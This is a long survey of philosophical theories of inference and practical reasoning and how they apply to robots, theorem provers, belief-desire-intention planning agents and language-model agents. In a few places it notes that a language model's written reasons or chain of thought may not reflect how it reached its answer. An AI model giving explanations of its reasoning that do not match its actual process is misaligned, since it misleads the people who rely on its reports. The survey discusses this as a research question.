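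Others doubt that every inference involves a taking. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that takings cannot explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily think they gain by inference. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, replaces the belief that a conclusion follows with a feeling that it does. An engineer could imitate such a feeling by having the program produce a signal with each step and stop when the signal is weak.

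In *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, Hlobil objects that every theory can define "taking" in its own way. He prefers to start from a fact that is hard to deny, which is that it is absurd to say, "It rained last night; therefore, the streets are wet; but that's a bad inference." The speaker seems to contradict herself, but drawing an inference is an act, and it is not obvious how an act can contradict a statement. Hlobil thinks a good theory must explain this, and that neither Boghossian's early account nor Broome's does.

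### Following a rule

Broome holds that a thinker reasons when she operates on the contents of her attitudes by following a rule. Suppose she believes that if platypuses lay eggs, they are not mammals, and then learns that they lay eggs by seeing one do so. She reasons if she derives from these two contents, for instance by modus ponens, that platypuses are not mammals. He thinks she need not be able to state the rule, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. The rule can even be fallacious. Someone who believes that the streets are wet whenever it rains, and infers from wet streets that it rained, is still reasoning, though badly.

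Broome distinguishes following a rule from merely conforming to one, as a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity. For a thinker to be following a rule, he requires that the result seem right to her. By this he means that she thinks there is a right answer and that she has it, but recognises that she could be wrong and that checking would make sense. Suppose a pupil answers "1004" when asked for 1000 + 2. If he thinks addition stops at 1000 and has picked a number at random, checking would be pointless, so he is not following a rule. If he thinks arithmetic determines the answer, he is following a rule, though not the usual one.

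Broome argues that the pupil can break his own rule, even though whatever he does will seem right to him at the time. The right answer by his rule is the one that would come up most steadily if he kept repeating the calculation. If he adds a long column of numbers ten times and gets 4,312 eight times and 4,212 twice, then 4,212 is wrong by his own standard. He has no such standard if no answer is stable.

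This account is easier to turn into a design than Boghossian's, because it describes dispositions that an engineer could look for or build. But McHugh and Way (2015), in *Broome on Reasoning*, find no obvious link between operating on contents by a rule and doing it well. The standards for building a house come from what a house is for. McHugh and Way suggest that reasoning also has a purpose, which is to arrive at correct attitudes, such as true beliefs.

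### Thinking about propositions

According to Pettit, his robot lacks the ability to think about the propositions it believes. A reasoner who asks what follows from her beliefs forms further beliefs about propositions. At least one of these, the belief that her premises imply her conclusion, must help cause her to accept the conclusion.

This probably requires symbols. Nobody can look at a proposition, but a sentence can stand for one. If the woman has the sentence "the streets are wet" in mind, she can consider what it means before she accepts it, and compare it with other sentences.

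Broome accepts that someone who reasons from beliefs to a belief has at least an implicit belief linking the premises to the conclusion, but he denies that this linking belief makes the process reasoning. In his analogy, only humans can have the right to vote, and humans have two legs, but having two legs contributes nothing to the right. He thinks the disposition to follow a rule controls the process. He also thinks Pettit's account fails for reasoning that ends in an intention.

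Someone building a reasoning machine would have to choose between Broome's account and Pettit's. On Broome's account, the machine could reason by applying a rule to its representations without representing the rule or what implies what, whereas on Pettit's it would need to be able to represent its own possible beliefs and the relations between them.

### Inference without knowing one's reasons

People often reach a conclusion without knowing what led them to it. In *Inference without Reckoning*, Siegel imagines a customer standing in line at a post office who comes to think the clerk is kind. The customer responds to the clerk's tone of voice, friendly manner and way of handling packages, but could not identify these features or explain how they indicate kindness.

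Siegel counts this as inference because the conclusion's justification depends on the information. If those features are good evidence of kindness, the belief is better founded than if the clerk merely moves carefully out of habit. Siegel therefore denies that a person must be able to become aware of why she draws an inference. On her view, inference is reaching a conclusion by responding to information in a distinctive way.

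Boghossian could reply that the customer takes those features to support the conclusion without knowing that she does. Siegel answers with a dilemma. If the customer takes the conclusion to be supported merely by some feature or other, this leaves out the particular features that move her. If she takes those very features to support it but has no access to the fact that she does, it is hard to see how this differs from simply responding to them.

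Siegel does not analyse this kind of response further, but she distinguishes it from several others. Someone who moves from "sixteen people fit in this room" to "sixteen days till the next full moon" is responding to the rhythm of the words. Someone who thinks of pepper whenever she thinks of salt is responding to a concept, whatever she believes about salt. Sometimes people fail to respond to information at all. In a virtual-reality experiment, participants picked up tall blocks, some of which shrank before they could be put down. Many participants still put the shrunken blocks with the tall ones. On Siegel's reading, they failed to reason from the change in size, rather than reasoning badly from it.

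Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, distinguish inference from association in a way that psychologists can test. Inferences respond to evidence. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that pranksters have always shown her yellow ones, will stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. Arguments do not weaken an association, which fades only when the two things repeatedly occur apart.

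They also require an inference to follow a logical rule, which applies whatever the premises are about. They cite an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then saw p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice it. This made q easier to process, but seeing q in the same way did not make p easier to process. An association between p and q should have worked in both directions, so this is good evidence that people can apply modus ponens without noticing one of the premises. Whether a process that is never conscious counts as reasoning is a separate dispute.

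In another example, people who go through an unpleasant initiation often end up liking the group more, although associating it with the unpleasantness should make them like it less. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that these people infer that the group must be excellent, since they would be stupid to suffer for a poor one, and they are not stupid. The effect disappears in people who think they are stupid and therefore lack the second premise.

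### Commitments, and a much broader definition

The philosopher Robert Brandom starts from what people do when they give one another reasons. When the woman says the streets are wet because it rained, she takes on commitments that others can hold her to. If someone asks how she knows, she owes an answer. If she learns that the rain fell only on the next town, she is no longer entitled to her conclusion and has to withdraw it or find another reason for it.

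This helps explain why Hlobil's sentence is absurd. A speaker who says "therefore" commits herself to the step, and by calling it a bad inference she rejects it at the same time. Private inference is harder to explain this way because nobody hears it. In *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference*, Blake-Turner (2020) makes commitment part of the thinker's own act of inferring, instead of requiring her to represent the premises as supporting the conclusion.

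*Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (Laukaityte and Colombo, 2025) proposes a much broader definition, meant to preserve scientists' practice of saying that brains, or even single cells, make inferences. It defines an inference as any rationally evaluable transition from input and current representations to an output representation, in the context of information relevant to an organism. Inference in this sense requires neither language nor consciousness. Laukaityte and Colombo judge how rational a transition is partly by its speed, economy and usefulness in guiding action, and they expect a continuum from merely causal processes to conscious reasoning in words.

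Laukaityte and Colombo's definition doesn't explain what separates the two mornings. The gloomy woman also moves from two representations to a third, and an observer can evaluate the result. Laukaityte and Colombo can say that her first transition is closer to the inferential end of the continuum, but to explain why, they would need something like the narrower accounts' conditions.

### Three machines

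These definitions classify three machines differently. The first is Pettit's robot. Suppose its memory records three cylinders, but its camera detects only two standing. Its program then makes it represent the third as fallen, and it goes to look behind a box. The second machine is the theorem prover, working from the premises about rain. The third is a language model that reads the same premises and writes, "So the streets are wet."

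A dagger marks the verdicts that Boghossian and Pettit themselves give. The others come from applying criteria that philosophers developed mainly for people and animals.

| What inference requires | Robot | Theorem prover | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the premises to support the conclusion | No† | No† | No† |
| Following a rule, with a result that seems right | No | Rule only | Possibly |
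| Thinking about propositions | No† | In part | Possibly |
| Responding to information in the right way | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| Taking on commitments | No | No | Possibly, within a conversation |
| A rationally evaluable transition | Yes | Doubtful | Possibly |

Boghossian denies that any machine makes inferences. He argues that people do not hold machines responsible for their reasoning, and at most blame or credit the machines' designers, builders or users. He also excludes animals and the human visual system, because he thinks inferring requires the ability to control what one does.

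The robot moves from two representations to a third without any sense that it might have made a mistake. It may scan the table again, but this checks its camera, not the move from the first two representations to the third. The robot in Pettit's later version of the example adjusts to bottles of different shapes and sizes, so it is more flexible, but it still has no thoughts about propositions. The original robot comes closer to reasoning on Siegel's account, which doesn't require a reasoner to know what it is responding to. But it is doubtful whether the robot's representation of the third cylinder can be justified or unjustified, as a belief can. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would probably deny that the robot makes an inference because its rule is about cylinders and is not a logical rule. They reject a built-in routine leading from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" for the same reason.

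Broome says that reasoning operates on meanings. The theorem prover applies a logical rule, but it would do exactly the same if "rain" meant "snow". His standard of rightness also fits the prover badly, because the prover gives the same answer every time. Unless the hardware fails, its steady answer can never differ from the one it has just given. A separate program that checks each proof can find errors in the prover's code, but the prover has no disposition to doubt its results.

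The prover also does not believe its premises. This does not necessarily rule out inference, since people also infer from suppositions they do not accept, and Wright (2012) suggests distinguishing inference in general from coming to a conclusion. But a person who explores a supposition can go on to believe or reject it, and the prover can do neither. It handles sentences and what follows from them, much as Pettit requires, but it has no beliefs to correct. It also falls short of Brandom's criterion. A person with contradictory premises would have to give something up, but a prover that uses classical logic can derive anything from them, because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. Even Laukaityte and Colombo's broad definition fits the robot better than the prover, because the robot's representations guide its actions in its surroundings.

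The language model's "so" is weak evidence, like any other human-looking reason it writes. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues more generally that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what these networks compute. It treats a model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes a limited stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). On this view, output that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities in text.

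This description is accurate, but it doesn't rule out reasoning, because it also fits systems that apply rules of inference. Consider a theorem prover that writes each step on a tape, reads back a limited stretch of it and then writes the next symbol. It applies modus ponens, yet it is also a Markov kernel, one that always gives a single symbol a probability of 1. To find out whether a language model applies modus ponens too, researchers need to know how it computes its probabilities.

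Language models fit Broome's account better than theorem provers do in one respect. They usually choose each word partly at random, so a model that adds the same column of numbers ten times may give one answer eight times and another twice. The less frequent answer can then count as a mistake by the model's own standard. On Broome's account, the model would also need something like the result seeming right to it, and a model that rechecks a sum and corrects it behaves as if it had this.

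A language model can also write sentences about whether one claim follows from another, as Pettit requires, but they count as reasoning only if they affect its conclusion. On Siegel's more permissive account, even if the reason a model gives had no effect on its answer, the model may still have inferred the answer from other information, like the customer at the post office. A false explanation is therefore evidence that the model did not take its premises to support its answer and was not guided by a thought about propositions, but it is not evidence against inference in Siegel's sense.

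In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies Brandom's standard to a short answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad asks whether the model takes on commitments or only produces text that looks like reasons. Within a conversation, a model can defend a claim when challenged and withdraw it when given a counterexample. In a new conversation without added memory, it has no record of the withdrawal. A person who withdrew a claim on Monday and asserted it again on Tuesday would owe an explanation.

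### Disagreements about the word and about the machine

Some of these disagreements are only about the word "inference". Boghossian says he is choosing the notion that matters to epistemology, and he allows that transitions sensitive to content may well explain what people call inference in animals and machines. He could agree with Laukaityte and Colombo about every state and cause in the robot as it looks behind the box and still disagree with them about whether it had inferred anything. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum note that some philosophers ask how inference passes justification from premises to conclusions, while others ask what kind of psychological process it is.

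People could start or stop holding a machine responsible without any change in the machine. Boghossian's demand for control, however, concerns how the machine is built, because a program that can stop at a step, reconsider it and refuse to take it needs parts that a simpler program lacks.

Inference and association would produce different behaviour. An experimenter could tell a language model that all bananas in a certain country are red, then ask about the colour of the fruit bowls there. A model that only associates bananas with yellow should keep returning to yellow. She could also replace "rain" and "wet" with invented words, so that the model could not rely on having read about wet streets. Correct answers would still not show how the model reached them. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, argues that researchers who look for deduction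 in behaviour should distinguish logic from reasoning when they set their standards.

Hlobil's absurd sentence suggests a test for taking. An experimenter lets a system draw a conclusion and act on it, then persuades the system that the step was invalid, without changing its premises or giving it evidence against the conclusion. If the system held the conclusion because it judged that the premises supported it, the system should stop relying on the conclusion. If it agrees that the step was bad but carries on as before, its earlier judgement probably played no part. The system might still have been responding to the premises, and the experimenter could test this by removing one of them. Low self-esteem seems to remove a premise in this way in the initiation studies.

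An engineer could also give Pettit's robot the ability he describes. The robot would store its representations as sentences and use a theorem prover to look for contradictions among them. Suppose it stores one sentence from its camera, that cylinder 3 is standing, and another from a pressure sensor in the table, that something is lying at the same spot. Given a third, that nothing else is there, the prover would derive a contradiction, and the robot would look again before acting. Unlike Pettit's original robot, this one could detect conflicts that its designer had not anticipated, as long as its sentences can express them and its prover can find them. It would still need a way to decide which sentence to give up.

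## Practical deliberation in agents programmed to plan

A theorem prover could help Pettit's robot work out that cylinder 3 is down, but no number of such conclusions would make the robot lift it. Reasoning about facts ends in a belief, whereas practical reasoning ends in an intention. Kauppinen (2016), in *Practical Reasoning*, reports Broome's argument that reasoning can produce an intention but not the action itself. Suppose someone reasons her way to an intention to press a key, but sudden paralysis stops her. Her reasoning contains no mistake, and more of it would not help her.

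### Instrumental and enkratic reasoning

Ordinary deductive logic does not fit practical reasoning well. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, discusses an example based on Aristotle. A doctor wants to heal a man. The man will be healed if his humours are balanced, they will be balanced if he is heated, and he will be heated if someone rubs him. So the doctor decides to rub him. This reasoning is invalid as a deduction, like inferring from wet streets that it rained, but it is a sensible way to reach a decision.

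Broome's explanation is that practical reasoning depends on the type of each attitude as well as on its content, because a person can believe or intend the same proposition. Suppose the robot stores the sentence "cylinder 3 will be upright at noon". If the robot believes this, perhaps because a technician is coming, it can leave the cylinder alone. If it intends this, it has to find a way to bring it about. Broome therefore attaches a mark to each content, and a rule of reasoning applies to the marked contents. In his example of the conference, the reasoning goes from

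⟨I shall attend the conference; intention⟩ and ⟨if I do not register in advance, I shall not attend; belief⟩

to

⟨I shall register in advance; intention⟩.

English usually omits the mark, so "I shall attend the conference" can express either a belief or an intention. If all three sentences expressed beliefs, they would form a valid argument that someone could use to predict her own registration. Broome thinks the practical version needs stronger premises. The person must believe that registering is a means to attending, and that registering is up to her. If her secretary handles registrations, she can correctly conclude that she will be registered, but she should not intend to register herself. If she can get there only by sharing a lift with a colleague who makes sure that everyone registers, her registration is a side effect of the lift rather than a means to attending. A program that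 stored only the three unmarked sentences could not distinguish these cases.

Enkratic reasoning starts from a belief about what one ought to do. In Kauppinen's formulation, rationality requires that if you believe you ought to do something, and believe you will do it if and only if you intend to, then you intend to do it. Someone is akratic if she believes that she ought to stop eating chocolate and that stopping is up to her, but does not intend to stop.

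She could meet the requirement by forming the intention or by giving up the belief. But as Kauppinen notes, these do not seem equally rational, because not intending to stop is no reason to think that chocolate is fine. Broome deals with the same problem in instrumental reasoning by adding rules about which attitudes a person may base on which others. She may base an intention to register on her intention to attend, but may not stop believing that registration is necessary because she does not intend to register. If a programmer writes a rule that runs only from the end to the means, the agent's reasoning has this asymmetry without any added rules.

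Instrumental reasoning is much easier to program than enkratic reasoning. The planning agents described below have goals and ways of ranking them, but most have no beliefs about what they ought to do. An agent without such beliefs cannot be akratic, but only because akrasia requires a belief of this kind.

### What an intention does once formed

Most philosophers used to think that intentions were reducible to beliefs and desires. In 1987, Michael Bratman argued that intentions about the future have a role of their own, which matters most to agents with limited time and computing power. According to lecture notes by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), an agent with an intention has to find a way to carry it out, and rules out other intentions that conflict with it. The agent also tracks whether it has succeeded, and tends to try again if it fails.

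Suppose a woman intends to fly to Paris on Tuesday. She now has to find a flight. She no longer considers seeing the dentist in London that afternoon, and if the airline's website crashes, she tries again later. A desire to go need not have any of these effects. She can also reasonably want to be in both Paris and Rome on Tuesday, but not intend both.

Intentions thus save an agent from deciding everything at once. Thomason points out that even a moderately sized menu and wine list can allow more than 400,000 different meals. Someone who has already chosen the fish only has to find a wine that goes with it.

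### The belief-desire-intention loop

Computer scientists turned Bratman's account into a design for software, the belief-desire-intention architecture. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, write its basic program as a loop. Slightly simplified, the agent repeats these steps:

1. Observe the environment.
2. Update its beliefs.
3. Decide whether to reconsider its intentions. If not, go to step 7.
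4. Generate options from its beliefs and current intentions.
5. Filter the options, and commit to the ones that remain as its intentions.
6. If its current plan no longer suits its beliefs and intentions, make a new one.
7. Carry out the next action in the plan, and return to step 1.

Steps 4 and 5 are deliberation in the narrow sense, in which the agent decides what to achieve. Step 6 is means-ends reasoning, in which the agent decides how.

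Suppose the robot on the table runs this program. Its camera shows that cylinder 3 is down in the far corner, and its battery is at 40 per cent. It has no intentions yet, so it deliberates between raising the cylinder and recharging. It believes it has enough power for the job, so it commits to raising the cylinder. It makes a plan to drive to the middle of the table, drive to the corner, grip the cylinder and lift it. Then it drives to the middle.

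On the second pass, the camera shows that cylinder 5 has fallen right beside the robot. The robot updates its beliefs. If it reconsiders, it may commit to raising both cylinders and make a new plan that starts with the nearer one. If it does not reconsider, it drives past cylinder 5 to the corner.

Suppose the robot drives on, and a visitor then stands cylinder 3 up. On the third pass, the robot comes to believe that the cylinder is upright. In this version of the loop, it checks its plan only when it reconsiders its intentions. If it decides not to reconsider, it will grip and lift a cylinder that it believes is already standing. Its action then doesn't fit its belief, which breaches one of Pettit's standards. Pettit's original robot, which never deliberates, would have turned away. The capacity to deliberate can therefore make an agent less rational in the belief-based sense, unless the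 agent also reconsiders at the right times.

The loop also does not specify how much reasoning the agent does. A programmer can implement step 5 as a careful comparison of the options or as a fixed table that ranks recharging below lifting. With the table, the robot still has an explicit intention, but it did not form that intention by reasoning.

### From a decision tree to an intention

Decision theory is one way to compare options. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) showed how an agent can turn the result of that comparison into an intention. Its example is Phil, a politician who is sure to keep his seat in the House of Representatives if he stands again. He could also run for the Senate or retire, and he can hold an opinion poll before he decides. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300 to him, keeping his House seat 200, and losing the Senate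 race 100.

A decision tree for this problem contains branches that Phil controls, such as holding the poll, and branches he doesn't control, such as its result. Rao and Georgeff separate them by turning each combination of a poll result and an election result into a possible world with its own probability. This gives four worlds, in which the only branches are Phil's choices. These worlds represent his beliefs. Removing the options he doesn't want to pursue, such as retirement, leaves his goals, and removing all but the best plan leaves his intentions. On this model, an agent that intends an option must also have it as a goal and believe that it is available.

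Which plan is best depends on the decision rule. The maximin rule ranks options by their worst possible outcomes. The worst outcome of running for the Senate is 100, so Phil intends to stand for the House whatever happens, with or without a poll. If he maximises expected value instead, he should run for the Senate when

300p + 100(1 − p) > 200

where p is his chance of winning. This holds when p is above 0.5. In the example, the poll has a probability of 0.42 of finding that a majority approves of the switch. Suppose his chance of winning would then be 60 per cent, and would otherwise be 30 per cent. Without a poll, his chance is about 43 per cent, so he stays in the House, for a value of 200. With a poll, he can run for the Senate only if the majority approves, which is worth 0.42 × 220 + 0.58 × 200, or about 208. He therefore forms a conditional intention: to hold the poll, then run for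 the Senate if the majority approves and for the House if not.

An earlier intention can save Phil much of this calculation. If he had already intended to run for the Senate, the tree would have no branches for the House. The method still requires him to know his options and to put all the outcomes on one scale. Thomason doubts that this is always possible. For example, a factory scheduler has to meet delivery dates, limit unfinished work, keep machines busy and avoid disruption. Sales staff and production managers weigh these goals differently, and there may be no single utility function that reconciles them.

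### Pollock's OSCAR

The philosopher John Pollock designed a different kind of reasoning agent, OSCAR, around a theory of how beliefs support one another. His *Rational Cognition*, a draft book on this theory, distinguishes epistemic cognition, which is about what to believe, from practical cognition, which is about what to do.

Pollock gives several reasons for separating epistemic cognition from practical cognition. If believing were something people do, and deciding what to believe were a practical decision, the agent would face an infinite regress. Each practical decision depends on beliefs about the situation, and adopting those beliefs would require another decision, which would depend on further beliefs. Epistemic cognition also cannot replace practical cognition, because an agent that concludes that it should do something still has to decide to do it.

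Belief and action also differ in how an agent should handle ties. Suppose someone trusts Jones and Smith equally, and Jones tells her that it is raining while Smith tells her that it isn't. She should not believe either of them without more evidence. But if she has to choose between two equally good actions, she should pick either one. A program that handled both kinds of tie the same way would either form beliefs at random or be unable to act.

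OSCAR reasons defeasibly, meaning it can draw a conclusion from good but incomplete evidence and withdraw it later. In the previous section, the robot's camera showed cylinder 3 standing while a pressure sensor indicated that something was lying in the same place. An agent like this that trusted both equally would suspend judgement. If it then learned that the camera was showing an old image, it would stop relying on the camera and accept the sensor's reading. This information defeats the argument from the camera without supporting the opposite conclusion, since an old image is not evidence that the cylinder has fallen.

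Pollock's program, OSCAR, could reason in this way with statements in first-order logic, which can express claims about all or some members of a group. He applied it to the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a target. The program has to conclude that the gun stays loaded during the wait, without a separate rule for everything that waiting leaves unchanged. OSCAR could also make plans, assuming by default that steps towards different goals would not interfere with one another and trying to repair the plan when it found that they did. These were small problems that Pollock had already translated into logic, so they are weak evidence of how well OSCAR would have worked outside the laboratory.

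Most of OSCAR's planning counts as epistemic cognition, because it involves working out which plans would achieve a goal. Cognition becomes practical when the agent adopts a plan and acts on it. So on this theory, practical reasoning differs from reasoning about facts in only a fairly small part of the agent.

### When to think again

An agent that thinks for longer may find a better plan, but the world can change in the meantime. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action with its own value. Schut and Wooldridge use this idea in step 3 of the loop, where the agent decides whether to reconsider. The default is to carry out the next action in the current plan, and the value of thinking is

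expected utility of the action chosen after thinking − expected utility of the default action − cost of the time taken

The agent reconsiders its plan if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss from delay, and otherwise acts. Suppose the delay would lose the robot 1 point, and there is a 20 per cent chance that reconsidering would lead to a plan worth 6 points more than its current one. Reconsidering is worth 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 0.2 points, so the robot should stop and think. If cylinders fell less often and the chance were 10 per cent, reconsidering would be worth −0.4 points, and the robot should keep going.

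Working out this value also takes time, and an agent that did it thoroughly could spend longer deciding whether to think than thinking. Russell and Wefald therefore have the agent consider only one computation at a time and estimate its value as if it would have to act immediately afterwards. Schut and Wooldridge also assume that the agent already knows how likely its environment is to change, and that this likelihood never varies. They admit that these assumptions are demanding.

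David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared simpler policies. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. They used a simplified version of the Tileworld, which Pollack and Ringuette had designed for such comparisons (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990). The Tileworld simulates a robot in an unpredictable environment, and experimenters can adjust both. In the simplified version, the agent scores points by reaching holes in a grid, which appear and disappear as it moves.

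Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious ones did better when it changed fast. For example, suppose a hole is ten steps away, and each step or reconsideration takes one unit of time. A bold agent arrives after 10 units, whereas a cautious agent that reconsiders before every step needs 20. If the hole lasts 15 units, only the bold agent scores. If the hole disappears after 3 units, the bold agent wastes another 7 walking to it, while the cautious agent notices almost immediately and can turn to another hole.

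So no single degree of commitment is best in every environment. In Schut and Wooldridge's own Tileworld tests, their agent, which chooses when to reconsider, outperformed agents with fixed policies. This result supports using the value of computation, though the agent had the advantage of knowing how its environment changed.

### Whether planning agents can answer for their reasons

Kibble argues that belief-desire-intention agents are not fully rational. He doubts that their stored beliefs involve concepts, and he objects that they cannot defend what they say or do. The second objection draws on José Luis Bermúdez and Jürgen Habermas. Bermúdez holds that a theory of rationality should guide an agent's choices, provide a standard for assessing them, and help to explain and predict them. Habermas distinguishes three roots of rationality. Epistemic rationality concerns knowledge, teleological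 rationality concerns choosing means to ends, and communicative rationality is the ability to raise, challenge and defend claims. He holds that a speaker implicitly claims that her statement is true, sincere and appropriate, and must be ready to defend each claim.

Kibble thinks belief-desire-intention agents combine something like the first two roots but lack the third. He points to the languages designed for messages between such agents. In an influential early theory of these messages, an agent can accept or reject a request but cannot challenge it on specific grounds, and the sender cannot argue for it. Even a later proposal that took its idea of commitments from Habermas included no message for questioning or justifying those commitments.

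The doubt about whether a robot has concepts is weaker if its beliefs can be poorer than a person's and still count as beliefs, because programmers can add to them. If they add that fallen cylinders may roll, that rolling objects can drop off the table and that dropped objects may break, it is harder to insist that the robot has no idea what "down" means.

The lack of inner concepts also matters less on Dennett's view of agents, and *Anchoring Distributed Agency* takes a similar view. Such a view helps explain and predict an agent's actions, which is Bermúdez's aim, but it does not make the agent able to defend them.

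Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) try to build that ability in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*. They start with an agent that has learned to make ethical decisions, write out its implicit knowledge in a formal language, and use this to construct arguments that justify and explain each decision. These arguments are better than a plausible story invented afterwards, provided that the formal version captures what the agent learned. But Habermas also requires that the agent be able to change its mind in response to a good objection.

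*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) equips a reinforcement-learning agent with a module that contains normative reasons and an order of priority among them, using a formal theory by the philosopher John Horty. The module works out the agent's obligations in its current situation and blocks any action that conflicts with them. The agent's learned policy then chooses among the remaining actions.

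Suppose a delivery robot has promised to bring a parcel by noon and comes across someone who has fallen. The promise is a reason to drive on, and the fall is a reason to stop. If the reason to stop has priority, the module blocks driving on. If the module has no reason concerning falls, the robot continues, and a human "moral judge" can correct it. The module then improves its stock of reasons, which can affect later cases. Enkratic reasoning requires beliefs about what one ought to do, and such a robot has something like them. It can also respond to criticism, although it cannot dispute the judge's verdict or ask for the reasons behind it.

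*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) develops this approach into an architecture with three separate modules. It reports trial versions for reinforcement learning and language models, but illustrates the design mainly with imagined scenarios and leaves a full evaluation to future work.

*Aliens in the Space of Reasons?* (Heinrichs and Knell, 2021) discusses the view that much simpler systems, such as product recommenders, already take part in giving reasons. Kibble's standard suggests a way to test this. A user could object that the system mistook a gift she bought for something she wanted herself. A system that can take part in giving reasons should then withdraw the recommendations that depended on this mistake and keep the others. Many systems let users reject a recommendation, but this is only the kind of accepting or rejecting that Kibble found in the messages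 between planning agents.

### Joining planning agents to language models

Language models seem well suited to supply the conversation that Kibble found missing. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) describes ChatBDI, which uses a language model as an interface between people and belief-desire-intention agents. A user could ask such an agent why it is driving to the corner and receive an answer in English. The answer would be the agent's reason only if the language model took it from the agent's stored beliefs and intentions. An experimenter can read those beliefs and intentions and compare them with the answer. This check is much harder when a language model explains its own behaviour.

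Another approach uses the language model inside the agent's reasoning loop. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, which stores its beliefs in ordinary language and gives each plan a sentence describing when to use it. A model trained to judge entailment between sentences checks whether that description follows from the agent's beliefs. If the robot's plan for lifting applies when "a cylinder is lying on its side", the belief that "the tall one by the window has toppled over" could trigger it, even though no programmer has linked the two phrases.

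This partly answers Kibble's doubts about concepts, since the agent can recognise the same situation under many descriptions. But a trained network now makes the judgement that connects belief and plan, and rewording a belief without changing its meaning may change that judgement. An experimenter could test this by replacing a stored belief with a paraphrase and checking whether the agent still chooses the same plan. She could then delete the belief and check whether the agent stops choosing that plan.

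Combinations of belief-desire-intention agents and language models are still rare. *astra-langchain4j*, which adds calls to language models to an established toolkit for programming agents, reports that little work of this kind exists. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of how older designs relate to newer ones, classifies these hybrids as research prototypes.

Most developers instead let a language model run the whole process and choose when to observe, plan and act. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) measured how well four models do this. Its 50 tasks included stacking blocks and assigning patients to hospital beds, and ten were impossible. In one condition, a model received a description of the task and wrote a complete plan. In the other, it acted step by step in a simulation and could check the current state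 at any time. An action whose preconditions did not hold, such as putting a patient in an occupied bed, ended the attempt.

The best combination of model and method solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan, but only 40 per cent when it acted step by step. The simulation did not cause this gap, because an agent acting step by step could always have requested the full description, written a plan and then carried it out. But the agents checked the current state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions. Across both conditions, the models identified a task as impossible in 32 of 360 attempts.

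Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare these systems to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents. The comparison is rather generous, since a bold agent at least makes a complete plan before it stops thinking, whereas these systems probably often committed to an action before they had one. The scores are also weak evidence about current systems, because the four models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old and were not trained in long written reasoning.

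Making the agents think more often did not help. In one version, a second call to the same model reviewed every proposed action. Invalid actions ended 66 per cent of this version's attempts at solvable tasks, compared with 67 per cent without the reviewer. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 0.6 to 15 per cent, because every rejected proposal used up part of the agent's budget. The extra thinking added no new information, because the reviewer saw only what the agent had already seen and could not check the current state itself. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend having separate software check every action before it takes effect, instead of letting the model decide when to check.

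## Practical deliberation in language models that reason in words

In planning tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, language models often acted before they had a plan. Reasoning models are trained to respond to a request by writing out their thoughts before they act.

Suppose a woman asks a model that reasons in words to book her a train to a 14:00 meeting in another city. The model writes that the 12:10 arrives at 13:40 and the walk takes 25 minutes, so she would arrive too late, at 14:05. The 11:40 arrives at 13:10. The model writes that it will book the 11:40, and then books it. If a person wrote this, we would call it instrumental reasoning from an end and some beliefs to an intention. Whether the model is also deliberating depends on what role the text plays in producing the booking.

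### How a written step could work as a premise

A language model adds each token it writes to its input before choosing the next. By the time the model writes "too late", its input includes both the woman's request and the figure 14:05. On Broome's account, a reasoner operates on the contents of her attitudes. Sentences in the text could supply those contents.

A reasoning model is first pretrained on human text and trained to follow instructions. It then goes through another stage, which Millière and Buckner describe as teaching it to write a chain of thought before it answers. Developers typically use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which makes successful attempts, including the reasoning in them, more probable. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training favours whatever text tends to lead to right answers, whether or not it describes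 how the network reached them.

Millière and Buckner note that writing out a chain of thought also lets models solve problems with many dependent steps that a single pass through the network could not solve. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only so many operations in sequence before it has to produce a token. The model therefore has to use the tokens it writes for some of the work on such problems, though not necessarily through their ordinary meaning. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the written steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is correct, and that models can even do better after training on nonsensical steps.

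To book the train, the model needs other software. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), divides such an agent into a language model and a harness, ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools and returns their results. The model writes a booking command, the harness carries it out and adds the confirmation to the text, and the model continues from there. Unlike a belief-desire-intention agent, this agent doesn't need a separate store of intentions. Its closest readable equivalent to an intention is the sentence "I'll take the 11:40", which stays in the text and can guide later steps, such as ordering a taxi for 11:15.

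Much of the computation never appears in the text. When the network produces a token, it can draw on its activations for earlier tokens as well as on the words. The activations at "13:40" might contain the information that the train is too late before the model has written anything about the walk. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models can form a general mechanism for solving syllogisms, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override it when a valid conclusion conflicts with the facts.

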